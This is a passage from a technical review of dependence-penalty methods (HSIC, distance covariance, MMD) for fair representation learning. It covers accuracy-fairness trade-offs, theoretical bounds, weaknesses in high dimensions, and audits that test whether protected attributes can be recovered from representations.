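Accuracy fell by 2.3 to 4.1 points. Shkabrii and colleagues chose the model with the smallest parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of baseline accuracy, which made large losses almost impossible. The table therefore shows how much fairness can improve when accuracy may fall by up to 5%.

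Reusing the same settings with other image encoders, without the floor, reduced average precision on CelebA by 2.3 points with EfficientNetV2-S and by 9.3 points with MobileNetV4-S. The parity gap also fell further with MobileNetV4-S, from 51.6 to 19.3 points, compared with 50.6 to 31.2 for EfficientNetV2-S.

In Deep Fair Learning, Shi and colleagues considered the settings above their 95% accuracy floor and chose the one with the lowest average of two gaps. If none qualified, they chose the most accurate setting. The *true-positive gap* measures how much a model's predictions differ between two groups with the same true label, combined over all labels. The *score gap* is the largest difference between the groups' cumulative score distributions. Their penalty was conditional on the label, so it did not directly target the score gap. MOJI is a set of tweets labelled happy or sad, with the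 writer's dialect as the protected attribute. The protected attribute is age for Bank and gender for the other datasets.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | True-positive gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 77.7 → 79.2 | 3.6 → 3.4 | 12.5 → 7.3 |
| Bank | 90.7 → 90.6 | 2.4 → 2.3 | 11.3 → 8.2 |
| Bias in Bios | 79.8 → 77.9 | 15.6 → 9.0 | 6.7 → 6.2 |
| MOJI | 71.2 → 74.6 | 39.0 → 10.5 | 39.9 → 8.4 |
| CelebA, young | 85.0 → 79.5 | 26.7 → 2.4 | 49.7 → 11.1 |
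| CelebA, smiling | 80.5 → 77.8 | 7.7 → 5.4 | 16.6 → 7.1 |
| CelebA, wavy hair | 83.5 → 80.1 | 29.1 → 3.5 | 48.1 → 18.0 |

On Adult, the unpenalised model is a logistic regression while Deep Fair Learning uses a deep network, so the gain is not evidence that the penalty improves accuracy. In their work on the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary unpenalised network on Adult that reached 85.6% accuracy. The comparison on Bank also sets a logistic regression against a deep network.

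The gain on MOJI probably has a different cause. In its training data, 80% of the tweets in African-American English are happy, compared with 20% of those in Standard American English, a base-rate gap of 60 points. If the test tweets had the same gap, the bound would limit a model with a parity gap of 8.4 points to an accuracy of about 74.2%. Deep Fair Learning scored 74.6%, so the test tweets must have a weaker link between dialect and mood. A model that relies on the link in the training data then makes mistakes on the test tweets, and a penalty that discourages this reliance can improve accuracy.

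A penalty can also reduce accuracy without narrowing the gaps. Shi and colleagues predicted smiling with black hair as the protected attribute, where the gaps without a penalty were only 0.6 and 1.1 points. Adding the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and slightly widened both gaps. The gaps are worth measuring before deciding whether to add a penalty.

### What later users lose

Training a new head without the penalty doesn't recover the lost accuracy. When Shi and colleagues did this for the same task with the encoder frozen, accuracy changed by at most 0.65 points on the five tasks they compared. The true-positive gap rose by at most 0.5 points on the tabular and text datasets and by 2.0 points on the CelebA task.

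The penalty also lowers accuracy when the representation is reused for another task. Shkabrii and colleagues trained FairSplit to predict high cheekbones on top of three fixed image models, then trained new heads on the resulting representations to predict whether a person is young. Average precision on this second task was 3.0 to 4.3 points lower than with unpenalised representations. The parity gap fell from 21–24 points to 9–12, even though the new heads had no penalty of their own.

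### How the cost grows with λ

On Bias in Bios, Shi and colleagues measured how the accuracy loss changes as the penalty gets stronger. The row for λ = 0 comes from their main experiment.

| λ | Accuracy (%) | True-positive gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8 | 15.6 |
| 0.11 | 78.8 | 12.0 |
| 0.43 | 77.8 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 71.7 | 8.5 |
| 2.3 | 62.3 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 48.5 | 4.8 |

The first 6.2 points of improvement lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, while the next 0.9 points lowered it by another 6.1. An accuracy floor of 95% excludes the last three rows, so the published result for this dataset comes from the part of the curve where accuracy falls slowly.

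Early improvements in independence tend to reduce accuracy only slightly because the model can make them by changing predictions that were close to 50/50. If someone has a 52% chance of a positive label, switching the prediction from yes to no lowers its chance of being right from 52% to 48%. After that, the model has to change predictions that were very likely to be right, and each of those changes reduces accuracy far more.

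Lee and colleagues choose the penalty strength, λ, by looking at fairness first. They use *Jensen–Shannon divergence* to plot how far apart the groups' prediction distributions are, and let users pick the λ that meets their needs. Users can see the resulting loss of accuracy, but the method doesn't limit it in advance.

### Real limits and poor training

A *trade-off curve* shows the best performance possible at each level of dependence on S. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) defines two such curves. The *label-space* curve assumes an ideal representation built directly from Y and S, so it depends only on how the labels and groups are related. The *data-space* curve allows only representations computed from the input X, such as a photograph. No method can beat the label-space curve. Results between the two curves might become possible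 with better data about each person, and results below the data-space curve are possible with the existing data.

The label-space curve for accuracy and demographic parity follows from the bound above. With two groups of equal size and base rates of 30% and 11%, the best possible accuracy is 90.5% at a parity gap of 0, 93% at a gap of 5 points and 100% at a gap of 19 points. The curve for equalised odds is flat at 100%, because a perfect predictor has no gap. Any accuracy lost to a conditional penalty must therefore come from limits in the data or from the method.

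The data-space curve is harder to find because it requires the best encoder for every penalty weight. Sadeghi and colleagues note that training with HSIC by gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that encoder. Their closed-form encoder avoids this problem, but it uses a simplified version of HSIC, so the resulting curve is only near-optimal.

Dehdashtian and colleagues extended this approach to raw images and to conditional independence. Their method, U-FaTE, trains a feature extractor together with a closed-form encoder, fits an ordinary classifier on the result, and repeats this for many penalty weights. This produces trade-off curves between accuracy and fairness, which they compared with existing fair-learning methods and with representations from more than 1,000 pretrained models. Most fell well short of the curves. Fairness methods could therefore keep much of the accuracy they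 give up without becoming less fair.

If U-FaTE reaches higher accuracy than another method at the same gap, the other method is not optimal. If the two match, a third method might still beat both. Matching an estimated curve therefore doesn't prove that a method is optimal, since only the label-space curve is a true limit.

Several cheaper checks can also show that a loss is avoidable:

- **Compare with the label limit.** Calculate the minimum error from the base rates and the parity gap. If the model's error is far above it, the labels alone do not explain the loss.
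- **Look for a better setting.** In the Bias in Bios results, λ = 1 gives 9.4 points more accuracy than λ = 2.3 with about the same gap. The lower accuracy at 2.3 is not the price of that gap. Training may have gone wrong, or the penalty may be reducing dependence that this gap doesn't measure.
- **Compare with random replacement.** Take the unpenalised model and replace its prediction with the most common label for a random share of people. Replacing half the predictions halves the parity gap. A penalty that can't beat this is not worth using.

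Results from Liu, Chen and colleagues illustrate the last check. On Adult, with gender protected, their unpenalised model had an accuracy of 85.6% and a parity gap of 16.5 points. With an HSIC penalty on predictions, accuracy was 82.9% and the gap was 2.7 points. Reaching the same gap by random replacement would require replacing 84% of predictions and would lower accuracy to about 77%, so the penalty easily passes the check.

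Some published comparisons use baselines that do worse than plain logistic regression. On the Bank dataset, Shi and colleagues report accuracies of 59% to 61% for four existing methods that act on predictions, compared with 90.7% for logistic regression. Three of the four also had larger score gaps than logistic regression. A method that loses 30 points of accuracy and makes the scores less fair has almost certainly been badly tuned, so beating it is weak evidence that a new method works well.

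### HSIC against other penalties

A fair comparison uses the same data preparation, networks and tuning effort for every method. Shkabrii and colleagues followed the protocol of *FFB* (2023), a benchmark for methods that build fairness into training. They tuned each method's own settings and applied the same 95% floor to every method. DiffMCDP, the gap penalty in this table, directly reduces the largest difference between the groups' score distributions. Each cell gives the parity gap followed by average precision.

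| Method | CelebA | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.8 / 84.5 | 19.4 / 76.7 |
| Adversarial training | 45.9 / 84.9 | 6.1 / 72.8 |
| Gap penalty | 20.4 / 80.6 | 3.0 / 73.6 |
| HSIC on predictions | 23.9 / 81.3 | 1.9 / 73.0 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 37.1 / 80.4 | 3.7 / 73.1 |
| FairSplit | 18.3 / 80.4 | 1.0 / 72.9 |

HSIC on predictions and the gap penalty performed about equally well. The gap penalty gave a smaller gap on CelebA and HSIC gave a smaller one on Adult, and in both cases the method with the smaller gap had slightly lower average precision. Adversarial training was less reliable. Its parity gap on Adult averaged 6.1 points across five runs with a standard deviation of 5.7, so some runs removed most of the gap and others did not.

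On Adult, three methods that lowered the parity gap also raised the equalised odds gap, which here is the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates. The equalised odds gap was 18.2 points without a penalty, 25.3 with adversarial training, 28.4 with the gap penalty and 31.1 with HSIC. It fell to 8.3 with FairSplit, which also targets demographic parity, so pursuing that goal does not always increase the equalised odds gap.

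Liu, Chen and colleagues tuned their penalties by cross-validation without a stated accuracy floor. Their simpler gap penalty compares only the groups' average predictions. On Adult, with gender protected, it gave an accuracy of 82.4% and a gap of 1.3 points, against 82.9% and 2.7 for HSIC. On ACS-I, a newer census dataset for predicting income, it gave 81.3% and 1.0 point, against 81.4% and 1.5 for HSIC. On COMPAS, HSIC reduced the gap further, to 1.8 points against 5.8, but its accuracy was a point lower. Because each method reached a different balance of accuracy and fairness, most of these differences don't show that one penalty is better than the other.

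Adversarial training does much better when it acts on the representation and compares people with the same label. Shi and colleagues tested one such method, CFair, with the same type of encoder as their distance covariance method. On Bias in Bios, CFair was slightly more accurate and both of its gaps were slightly smaller. On MOJI, CFair was 0.4 points more accurate, but distance covariance had smaller gaps. For predicting youth on CelebA, CFair had 82.1% accuracy and a score gap of 17.7 points, while distance covariance had 79.5% accuracy and a gap of 11.1 points.

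For a fixed head and a binary attribute, a simple gap penalty is a serious alternative to HSIC and distance covariance. However, it cannot hide S in the representation, and hiding S involves a separate trade-off between task accuracy and the success of attacks.

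## What a low value guarantees against a later classifier

A true distance covariance of exactly zero protects against every later classifier that reads only Z, and so does a true HSIC of zero with characteristic kernels. Real training doesn't reach exact zero, and no sample could confirm it. A small estimate limits the gap between groups if the later classifier is a smooth head, but it guarantees nothing if the classifier is unrestricted.

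### A bound for smooth heads

A kernel's function space contains functions of the form h(z) = ⟨w, φ(z)⟩, where φ(z) is the kernel's feature list and w is a list of weights. The norm of h is the length of the shortest such w. A group's average output is the dot product of w with that group's average feature list, μ₀ or μ₁. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so every head with a norm of at most M satisfies

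$$\big|E[h(Z)\mid S=1]-E[h(Z)\mid S=0]\big| = |\langle w,\mu_1-\mu_0\rangle| \le M\cdot\mathrm{MMD}$$

This argument doesn't depend on how h was chosen, so it also covers heads trained years later on other labels, as long as their norm is at most M.

For the distance kernel, squared distance covariance is 4p²(1 − p)² times squared MMD, where p is the share of people with S = 1. Substituting this gives the bound that Shi and colleagues prove for Deep Fair Learning:

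$$\text{gap} \le \frac{M}{2p(1-p)}\,\mathrm{dCov}(Z,S)$$

If h is the probability of accepting someone, the gap is the demographic parity gap. At a distance covariance of 0.01, the bound is 0.02M for two equal groups and about 0.105M when one group makes up 5% of the data. The bound is larger in the second case because distance covariance gives a rare group little weight, so the groups can differ more at the same value.

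The formula uses distance covariance, while Shi and colleagues train on its square. A logged penalty of 0.01 therefore means a distance covariance of 0.1 and a bound of 0.2M for equal groups. Halving the bound requires cutting the logged penalty to a quarter of its value.

With a conditional penalty, the same inequality holds within each label. But Shi and colleagues weight each label by the fourth power of its share, so for a given total penalty, the bound on a label's gap is inversely proportional to the square of its share. On Adult, where about 25% of people have high incomes, the bound on the true-positive gap is nine times as large as the bound on the false-positive gap. On Bias in Bios, the bound for an occupation with a 3% share is 100 times as large as the bound for professors, who have a 30% share.

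### What the norm measures

If Z is a single number, the norm for the distance kernel has a simple formula:

$$M^2 = \int h'(z)^2\,dz$$

A head that rises from 0 to 1 over a width w has slope 1/w, so its norm is 1/√w. The norm grows as the rise gets steeper and is infinite for a sharp cut-off.

In the four-type population, where z is 0 or 2 for S = 0 and always 1 for S = 1, the distance covariance is 0.354 and the bound is 0.707M. A head that rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1 and returns to 0 at z = 2 has a norm of √2, so the bound on its gap is 1, which is exactly its actual gap. If the encoder shrinks Z a hundredfold, the distance covariance falls to a tenth of its value, but the slopes get steeper and the norm of the same head grows tenfold. The bound therefore stays at 1, provided that M is the norm of the head people will actually use.

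A sharp cut-off needs an extra step. Suppose the groups are equal in size and Z is spread evenly between 0 and 1 overall. Replacing the cut-off with a ramp of width w changes the gap by at most w/2. At a distance covariance of 0.01, the gap is therefore at most

$$\frac{0.02}{\sqrt{w}} + \frac{w}{2}$$

The best choice is w = 0.074, which limits any single cut-off to a gap of 11 percentage points.

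The more coordinates there are, the smoother a function must be to have a finite norm for the distance kernel. With m coordinates, it needs roughly (m + 1)/2 derivatives. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. These units put kinks in the network's output, so with two or more coordinates the norm is usually infinite. One can approximate such a network with a smooth function and add the approximation error, as Shi and colleagues do for yes-or-no decisions, but nobody knows that error for an arbitrary future network.

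### Replacing the head in practice

Shi and colleagues tested whether their gains hold with a new head. They froze the encoder, replaced the original head with a new classifier with one hidden layer, and trained that classifier on the task loss alone. They repeated this 20 times. Each table cell gives the gap in percentage points with no penalty, with the original head and with the new head.

| Task | True-positive gap | Score gap |
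|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3.6 / 3.4 / 3.5 | 12.5 / 7.3 / 7.5 |
| Bank | 2.4 / 2.3 / 2.7 | 11.3 / 8.2 / 8.7 |
| Bias in Bios | 15.6 / 9.0 / 9.5 | 6.7 / 6.2 / 6.8 |
| MOJI | 39.0 / 10.5 / 10.9 | 39.9 / 8.4 / 9.1 |
| CelebA, wavy hair | 29.1 / 3.5 / 5.5 | 48.1 / 18.0 / 19.5 |

The new head kept most of the large improvements, including 98% of the reduction in the true-positive gap on MOJI and 92% on Bias in Bios and CelebA. Some small improvements were lost. With the new head, the true-positive gap on Bank and the score gap on Bias in Bios were both larger than with no penalty. When the task was to predict youth on CelebA, the new head doubled the true-positive gap between men and women from 2.4 to 4.9 points, compared with 26.7 without a penalty.

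This is good evidence that the protection holds under honest reuse on the same task. It provides little evidence that S is safe from someone trying to recover it, because the new heads were trained only to predict Y. Shi and colleagues also point out that the experiment doesn't test their bound, which covers a different class of heads.

### Linear heads

Shkabrii and colleagues prove a bound for FairSplit that avoids the smoothness problem by covering only linear heads. Suppose the head has K outputs, reads d coordinates of Z and has no weight larger than B in absolute value. Its outputs are *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The distance between two groups' average logits is at most

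$$c\,B\sqrt{Kd}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_h,S)}$$

where Z_h is the part of Z that the head reads and HSIC uses linear kernels. For two groups, c = 1/(√2 p(1 − p)), and c√HSIC is exactly the distance between the groups' average representations. The remaining factor, B√(Kd), assumes that every weight is as large as the largest one and that the head points straight along the difference between the groups.

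Shkabrii and colleagues compared the bound with the true gap in logits on test data:

| Dataset | Groups | Smallest group (%) | Bound divided by true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 32.5 | 2.0 |
| CelebA, attractive | 2 | 41.7 | 2.4 |
| UTKFace | 3 | 19.1 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS | 4 | 5.0 | 14.3 |

A factor of two is tight for this kind of theorem. The bound is much looser on COMPAS because, with more than two groups, c is set for the case where the largest gap is between the two rarest groups.

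Making the representation smaller does little by itself to improve fairness, although the √d in the formula makes it seem helpful. On Adult, the unpenalised model's parity gap was 19.8 points with 32 coordinates and 17.5 with 512.

The bound has two further limits. First, it covers only average logits, and two groups with equal averages can still have very different acceptance rates if one group's scores are more spread out. Second, it uses HSIC with a linear kernel, while FairSplit trains with a Gaussian one. If the true Gaussian HSIC is zero, the linear HSIC is too, but a small Gaussian value doesn't show how small the linear value is, so the linear value has to be calculated after training.

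No theorem covers FairSplit with a nonlinear head, but Shkabrii and colleagues tested that case. FairSplit trained with a multi-layer head had a parity gap of 23.1 points on CelebA, compared with 18.3 for a linear head and 53.7 for an unpenalised model with the same multi-layer head. On UTKFace the figures were 17.5, 12.6 and 30.4. The penalty still reduced the gap, but the multi-layer head used some of the information that the linear head could not.

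### A small value with a perfect attack

Suppose Z is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 100 strips of equal width that alternate between only men and only women. Anyone who knows the pattern can identify everybody's sex from Z, so the total variation distance between the groups is 1, the largest possible value.

The distance covariance is only 0.0058 and the distance correlation is 0.018. A head with a single cut-off has a gap of at most two percentage points, so the low value protects against simple heads. It doesn't protect against a decision tree, which can learn all 99 boundaries if it has enough data. Standardising Z doesn't help, because it changes the scale of the coordinate but leaves the pattern just as fine.

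The pattern is also hard to detect in a batch. The true squared distance covariance is 0.000033, and with 1,024 people the random error in the unbiased estimate is more than four times as large. With 50,000 people, the error is still about 40% of the true value. But if Z and S were independent, the estimate from 50,000 people would typically differ from zero by only about a tenth of 0.000033, so a check on a sample this large would usually reveal the dependence.

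Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that no formula can convert HSIC with fixed Gaussian kernels into mutual information. They take two pairs of variables with different mutual information and shrink one variable in each pair until both pairs have the same HSIC. Shrinking a variable doesn't change its mutual information with the other, so the two pairs still differ in mutual information. Therefore, no table of "safe" HSIC values can exist without further assumptions about Z.

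A large value is more informative than a small one. With a Gaussian kernel, all similarities lie between 0 and 1. The part of the distribution that the two groups share cancels out of MMD. What remains is the total variation distance (TV) multiplied by the distance between the average feature lists of the two unshared parts, which is at most √2. Therefore

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge \frac{\mathrm{MMD}}{\sqrt2}$$

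In the four-type population with σ = 1, MMD is 0.596, so TV is at least 0.42 and the best attack has a balanced accuracy of at least 71%. Its actual balanced accuracy is 100%. A high dependence measure proves that S is exposed, but S can still be exposed when the measure is low.

### Why many coordinates make it worse

Representations often have hundreds of coordinates, and kernel and distance measures become less sensitive as that number grows. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that people believe otherwise partly because they confuse estimating a quantity with testing whether it is zero. The error in estimating MMD doesn't grow with the number of coordinates, but if MMD shrinks, the same error can hide it.

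A fair comparison has to keep the problem equally hard as coordinates are added. Reddi and colleagues did this by fixing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups, or the mutual information when testing independence. Some earlier simulations added a difference between the groups in every new coordinate, which made the problem easier and the tests look better than they were.

In one of their examples, both groups are normal with variance 1 in every coordinate, and their means differ by 1 in the first coordinate only. The best attack uses that coordinate and reaches 69% balanced accuracy, regardless of the number of other coordinates. Their formula for squared MMD, with a kernel width that grows as the square root of the number of coordinates, gives 0.18 for one coordinate and 0.0007 for 512. The median heuristic gives widths that grow at this rate, and no other rate does better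 in this example. In another example, with heavier-tailed Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, the median heuristic made MMD shrink exponentially, and much wider kernels worked better.

Distance correlation had the same problem. Reddi and colleagues generated pairs of normal vectors in which only four or eight entries of the joint covariance matrix linked different coordinates. A test based on distance correlation detected the dependence less often as they added coordinates. Removing the bias from the estimate made it more accurate but didn't restore the test's power.

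In high dimensions, energy distance can be almost zero even when two groups differ. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019) shows that it detects only differences in the groups' means and total variances. This happens because a squared distance adds up many coordinates, so most pairs of people are almost equally far apart. Over such a narrow range, distance is nearly linear in squared distance, and average squared distances depend only on means and total variances.

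A representation can reveal a person's sex exactly even when its distance correlation with sex is close to zero. For example, a representation could have 512 independent coordinates, each −1 or +1 with equal probability for men and standard normal for women, so that both groups have mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. A classifier could identify the men by checking whether all the coordinates are exactly −1 or +1, yet the distance correlation between the whole vector and sex is only about 0.0016. Even with 50,000 people, the random error in the unbiased estimate of squared distance covariance would be about 11 times the true value.

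Measuring one coordinate at a time would expose this immediately, because each coordinate has a squared distance covariance of 0.026 with sex.

Chakraborty and Zhang also describe a 2018 result showing that, as two vectors get longer while the number of people stays fixed, sample distance covariance comes to measure only linear dependence between individual coordinates. The usual t-test based on distance correlation then has no real power to detect a nonlinear relationship between vectors whose coordinates are uncorrelated. This could matter when S is a long vector, but matters less when S is a single column.

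Their remedy divides the coordinates into small groups and uses a distance that preserves nonlinear dependence within each group. Its computing time grows linearly with the number of coordinates. In high dimensions it can still miss dependence that appears only when coordinates from different groups are combined.

### From the training sample to new people

The bounds so far use the true dependence in the population. The estimate from the training data tends to be lower, because the encoder was adjusted to make that estimate small for the people in the data.

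Shi and colleagues address this with a theorem that limits the true dependence left by the trained encoder to that of the best possible encoder for the chosen λ, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. The best encoder may still leave some dependence, because λ sets the trade-off between removing dependence and preserving accuracy. The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee, and that the best encoder is unique apart from rotations, reflections and shifts.

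The theorem's bound shrinks too slowly to certify a real model. One of its terms shrinks as n^(−β/(2β + m)), where n is the number of people, m the number of coordinates and β the smoothness of the best encoder. With the 62 coordinates of the Bank dataset and β = 2, halving this term takes about 8.6 billion times as much data. The actual error may fall much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

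Measuring MMD on new data, after the encoder and kernel are fixed, gives a usable guarantee. With a Gaussian kernel and 5,000 new people from each group, a standard concentration inequality puts the true MMD at most 0.083 above the biased estimate, with 95% confidence. Even an estimate of zero would leave room for a gap of 0.083M. Reducing the 0.083 margin to 0.01 would take about 340,000 people per group. The guarantee would be valid for smooth heads but would still not cover the strips.

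### The guarantee for nonlinear erasure

Simai and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any later classifier. Their encoder computes Z from an existing embedding X, and a decoder tries to reconstruct X from Z and S together. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times HSIC(Z, S). As in FairDisCo, Z can leave S out because the decoder receives S separately, and training needs no task labels.

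The theory assumes that X is a one-to-one function of S and a hidden variable U, which contains all the other information and is independent of S. If Z is independent of S, then

$$I(X;Z) = H(X\mid S) - H(X\mid Z,S)$$

where I is mutual information and H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The first term on the right is fixed by the data. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, so Z keeps as much information about X as any representation independent of S can.

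This theorem protects against later classifiers only because it assumes that Z and S are independent. Perfect reconstruction ensures that Z stays useful. When reconstruction is imperfect, Simai and colleagues can still bound how much of U is lost, but that bound doesn't require independence, so it doesn't limit how much of S remains. They acknowledge that training isn't guaranteed to reach the ideal conditions. The theorem is therefore a good reason to minimise this loss, but a small HSIC doesn't guarantee that a later classifier will fail to recover S.

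The assumption that U and S are independent also fails whenever useful information is associated with the protected attribute, as occupation is with gender. Simai and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which U had three coordinates and S depended on the first, with the dependence ranging from none to complete. S had four possible values, and a neural network trained to recover it from Z stayed near the 25% accuracy expected from guessing at every level of dependence. As the dependence grew, Z lost more of the first coordinate but kept the other two almost perfectly. This is the right behaviour, but the evidence comes from one type of attack in a simple setting.

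### Certificates for every classifier

A guarantee against every classifier is possible if the encoder can produce only a few different outputs. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *FARE* (Fairness with Restricted Encoders). Their encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. A later classifier, however powerful, can only choose an answer for each cell.

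A simple version of the calculation shows why this helps. With k cells there are 2^k possible yes-or-no rules, and TV is the largest gap that any of them produces. Take n new people from each group, count how many fall in each cell, and calculate the TV between the two sets of counts. Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error for one rule, and allowing for all 2^k rules gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

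$$\mathrm{TV} \le \widehat{\mathrm{TV}} + \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

FARE's calculation differs in detail. With 20 cells, 5,000 people per group and 95% confidence, the added margin is 0.058. If the measured TV is 0.05, the true TV is at most 0.108. No attack on these representations can then exceed 55.4% balanced accuracy, and no head can have a demographic parity gap above 10.8 points. These limits also apply to future networks, as long as they use only Z and the new people come from the population where the model will be used.

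With 1,000 cells the margin would be 0.37, which is too large to be much use. An ordinary continuous representation can assign every person a different vector, so this calculation gives no useful limit for it.

The same certificate can be used with a penalty. After training an encoder with HSIC or distance correlation, its owner could choose 20 cluster centres from the training data, replace each person's vector with the number of the nearest centre, and release only that number. The penalty would help keep the groups mixed within each cell, and the guarantee would come from the counts. This loses detail, since a head that sees only the cell number can predict at most 20 of the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios.

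## Testing whether a later classifier can recover the attribute

The practical way to test whether Z reveals S is to try to recover S with classifiers that had no part in training the encoder. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) shows why the classifiers must be new. Elazar and Goldberg trained text encoders alongside a second network that predicted attributes such as the writer's race or gender from the representation. By the end of training, this network did no better than chance. Yet when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on the same representations, it predicted the attribute well above chance. A dependence penalty has no second network, but an encoder can similarly retain information about S that the penalty's kernel fails to detect.

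### The audit

1. Freeze the encoder and every later step that changes the vectors, such as normalising, rounding or adding noise. Attack exactly the vectors that other people will receive.
2. Collect labelled data on people whom the encoder has never seen. Divide them into a training set, a tuning set and a final set.
3. Train several kinds of attack classifier, such as logistic regression, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and neural networks of different depths. Give each protected group equal weight.
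4. Tune each attack as thoroughly as the task model. Restart the networks from several random seeds, and repeat the attacks after reducing the number of coordinates.
5. Pick the strongest attack on the tuning set and report its balanced accuracy on the final set.
6. Compare that figure with chance (50% for two groups, 25% for four) and with the same attacks on an unpenalised model.
7. Repeat the attacks among people with the same task label, or give the attack the label as an extra input.
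8. Run a permutation test of the dependence measure on the final set.

The test needs people the encoder was not trained on, because the encoder may have hidden S better among the people it was trained on. A separate tuning set prevents a smaller error, which comes from picking the best of several attacks by their scores on the final set. With 1,000 people per group in the final set, the balanced accuracy of an attack that only guesses has a standard error of 1.1 points. If ten such attacks made independent errors, the best of them would score about 51.7% on average. With 5,000 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for one attack extends about one point either side of its measured accuracy.

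Several kinds of attack are necessary because none is always the strongest. Simai and colleagues attacked their own erased representations on two sets of tweets, Dial-Mention and Dial-Sentiment, where the protected attribute is race, inferred from dialect. On Dial-Mention, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the attribute correctly 57.3% of the time and a four-layer network 52.9%, while always guessing the larger group would score 50.1%. On Dial-Sentiment, the network did better, scoring 64.1% to the nearest-neighbour classifier's 62.4%, while guessing would score 63.1%.

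Even a well-trained attack can miss information that remains in the vectors. In another experiment, Simai and colleagues tried to recover whether a prompt was toxic from a language model's internal vectors. After a linear correction that matched the two groups' means and covariances, new attacks reached 71.3% accuracy. Attacks that first undid the correction reached 84.9%, close to the 86.8% on untouched vectors. The correction was invertible, so undoing it added no information, and the best possible attack was equally accurate in both cases. If an attacker could know how the vectors were transformed, the audit should include attacks that use this knowledge.

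### Why plain accuracy can mislead

Many papers compare an attack's plain accuracy with the *majority rate*, the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. An attack can match the majority rate even when Z reveals a good deal about S.

Suppose 63% of tweets are in group 0 and 37% in group 1, and the representation sorts the tweets into two equal halves. Group 1 makes up 49% of the first half and 25% of the second. Group 0 is the larger group in both halves, so the most accurate attack always guesses group 0 and is right 63% of the time. An attack that guesses group 1 in the first half and group 0 in the second correctly identifies 66% of group 1 and 60% of group 0. Its balanced accuracy is 63%, compared with 50% for always guessing group 0. An attack trained with equal weight on the two groups learns to use this difference between the halves.

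### The permutation test

A permutation test looks for dependence without trying to identify anyone. It applies the shuffling check used during training to the final set. If b of the B shuffled values of HSIC or distance covariance are at least as large as the original, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

To test conditional independence when Y has a few values, shuffle S only among people with the same label.

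Anakok and colleagues use a faster version that approximates the shuffled HSIC values with a gamma distribution instead of generating them. They suggest checking the p-value at the end of training. Like the attacks, this check needs data from people who were not in the encoder's training data.

A high p-value can mean that the sample is too small. Simai and colleagues tested their representations on 20 separate samples of each size, with 500 shuffles per sample and a 5% threshold. If the representations were independent of the attribute, about one test in 20 would still reject independence.

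| Representation | 1,000 people | 2,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial-Mention, original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dial-Mention, erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Dial-Sentiment, original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dial-Sentiment, erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

An auditor with 1,000 people would have found no dependence in any of the erased samples. On Dial-Sentiment, the accuracy of all three alternative attacks also stayed within about a percentage point of the majority rate, but the test rejected independence in half of the samples of 5,000. Erasure still cut HSIC by a factor of at least 67 on Dial-Sentiment and 84 on Dial-Mention.

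The test also misses any dependence that its measure cannot detect, and in a very large sample it can reject independence because of a difference too small to identify anyone. An audit therefore needs both the test and the attacks.

### FairSplit's representations still reveal S

Shkabrii and colleagues attacked their own method with logistic regression and with a neural network that had two hidden layers of 256 units. They ran FairSplit on features from the frozen image model CLIP, with gender as the protected attribute, and attacked the half of the representation that the head reads. Logistic regression fell from about 98% balanced accuracy on unpenalised representations to between 50% and 64%. The network did far better:

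| Task | Network's balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Smiling | 95.9 |
| Young | 89.0 |
| High cheekbones | 97.2 |
| Wavy hair | 94.8 |

An audit that used only logistic regression would have judged some of these representations almost free of gender.

On the CelebA attractiveness task, where FairSplit trained the whole image encoder, even the linear attack succeeded. It reached 88.2% on the half of the representation passed to the head, compared with 85.7% on the unpenalised model's full representation. Yet FairSplit had cut the head's parity gap by about two-thirds.

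Shkabrii and colleagues also attacked other methods on three datasets. Each cell gives balanced accuracy for logistic regression and then for the network.

| Method | Adult (chance 50) | UTKFace (chance 33) | COMPAS (chance 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71.7 / 79.1 | 69.4 / 68.2 | 45.1 / 48.5 |
| Adversarial training | 80.0 / 80.1 | 70.0 / 66.4 | 48.7 / 47.8 |
| HSIC on predictions | 72.0 / 78.6 | 64.8 / 62.2 | 44.1 / 47.5 |
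| MMD-B-Fair | 68.9 / 79.3 | – | – |
| FairSplit | 60.5 / 78.5 | 48.9 / 60.6 | 25.3 / 35.2 |

On Adult, none of the penalties clearly changed how accurately the network recovered the attribute. The 78.5% accuracy on FairSplit's vectors implies a total variation distance of at least 0.57, so a head built to discriminate could have a parity gap of 57 points on the same vectors that give FairSplit's own head a gap of 1 point. The results were most encouraging on COMPAS, where FairSplit removed 57% of the network's advantage over chance.

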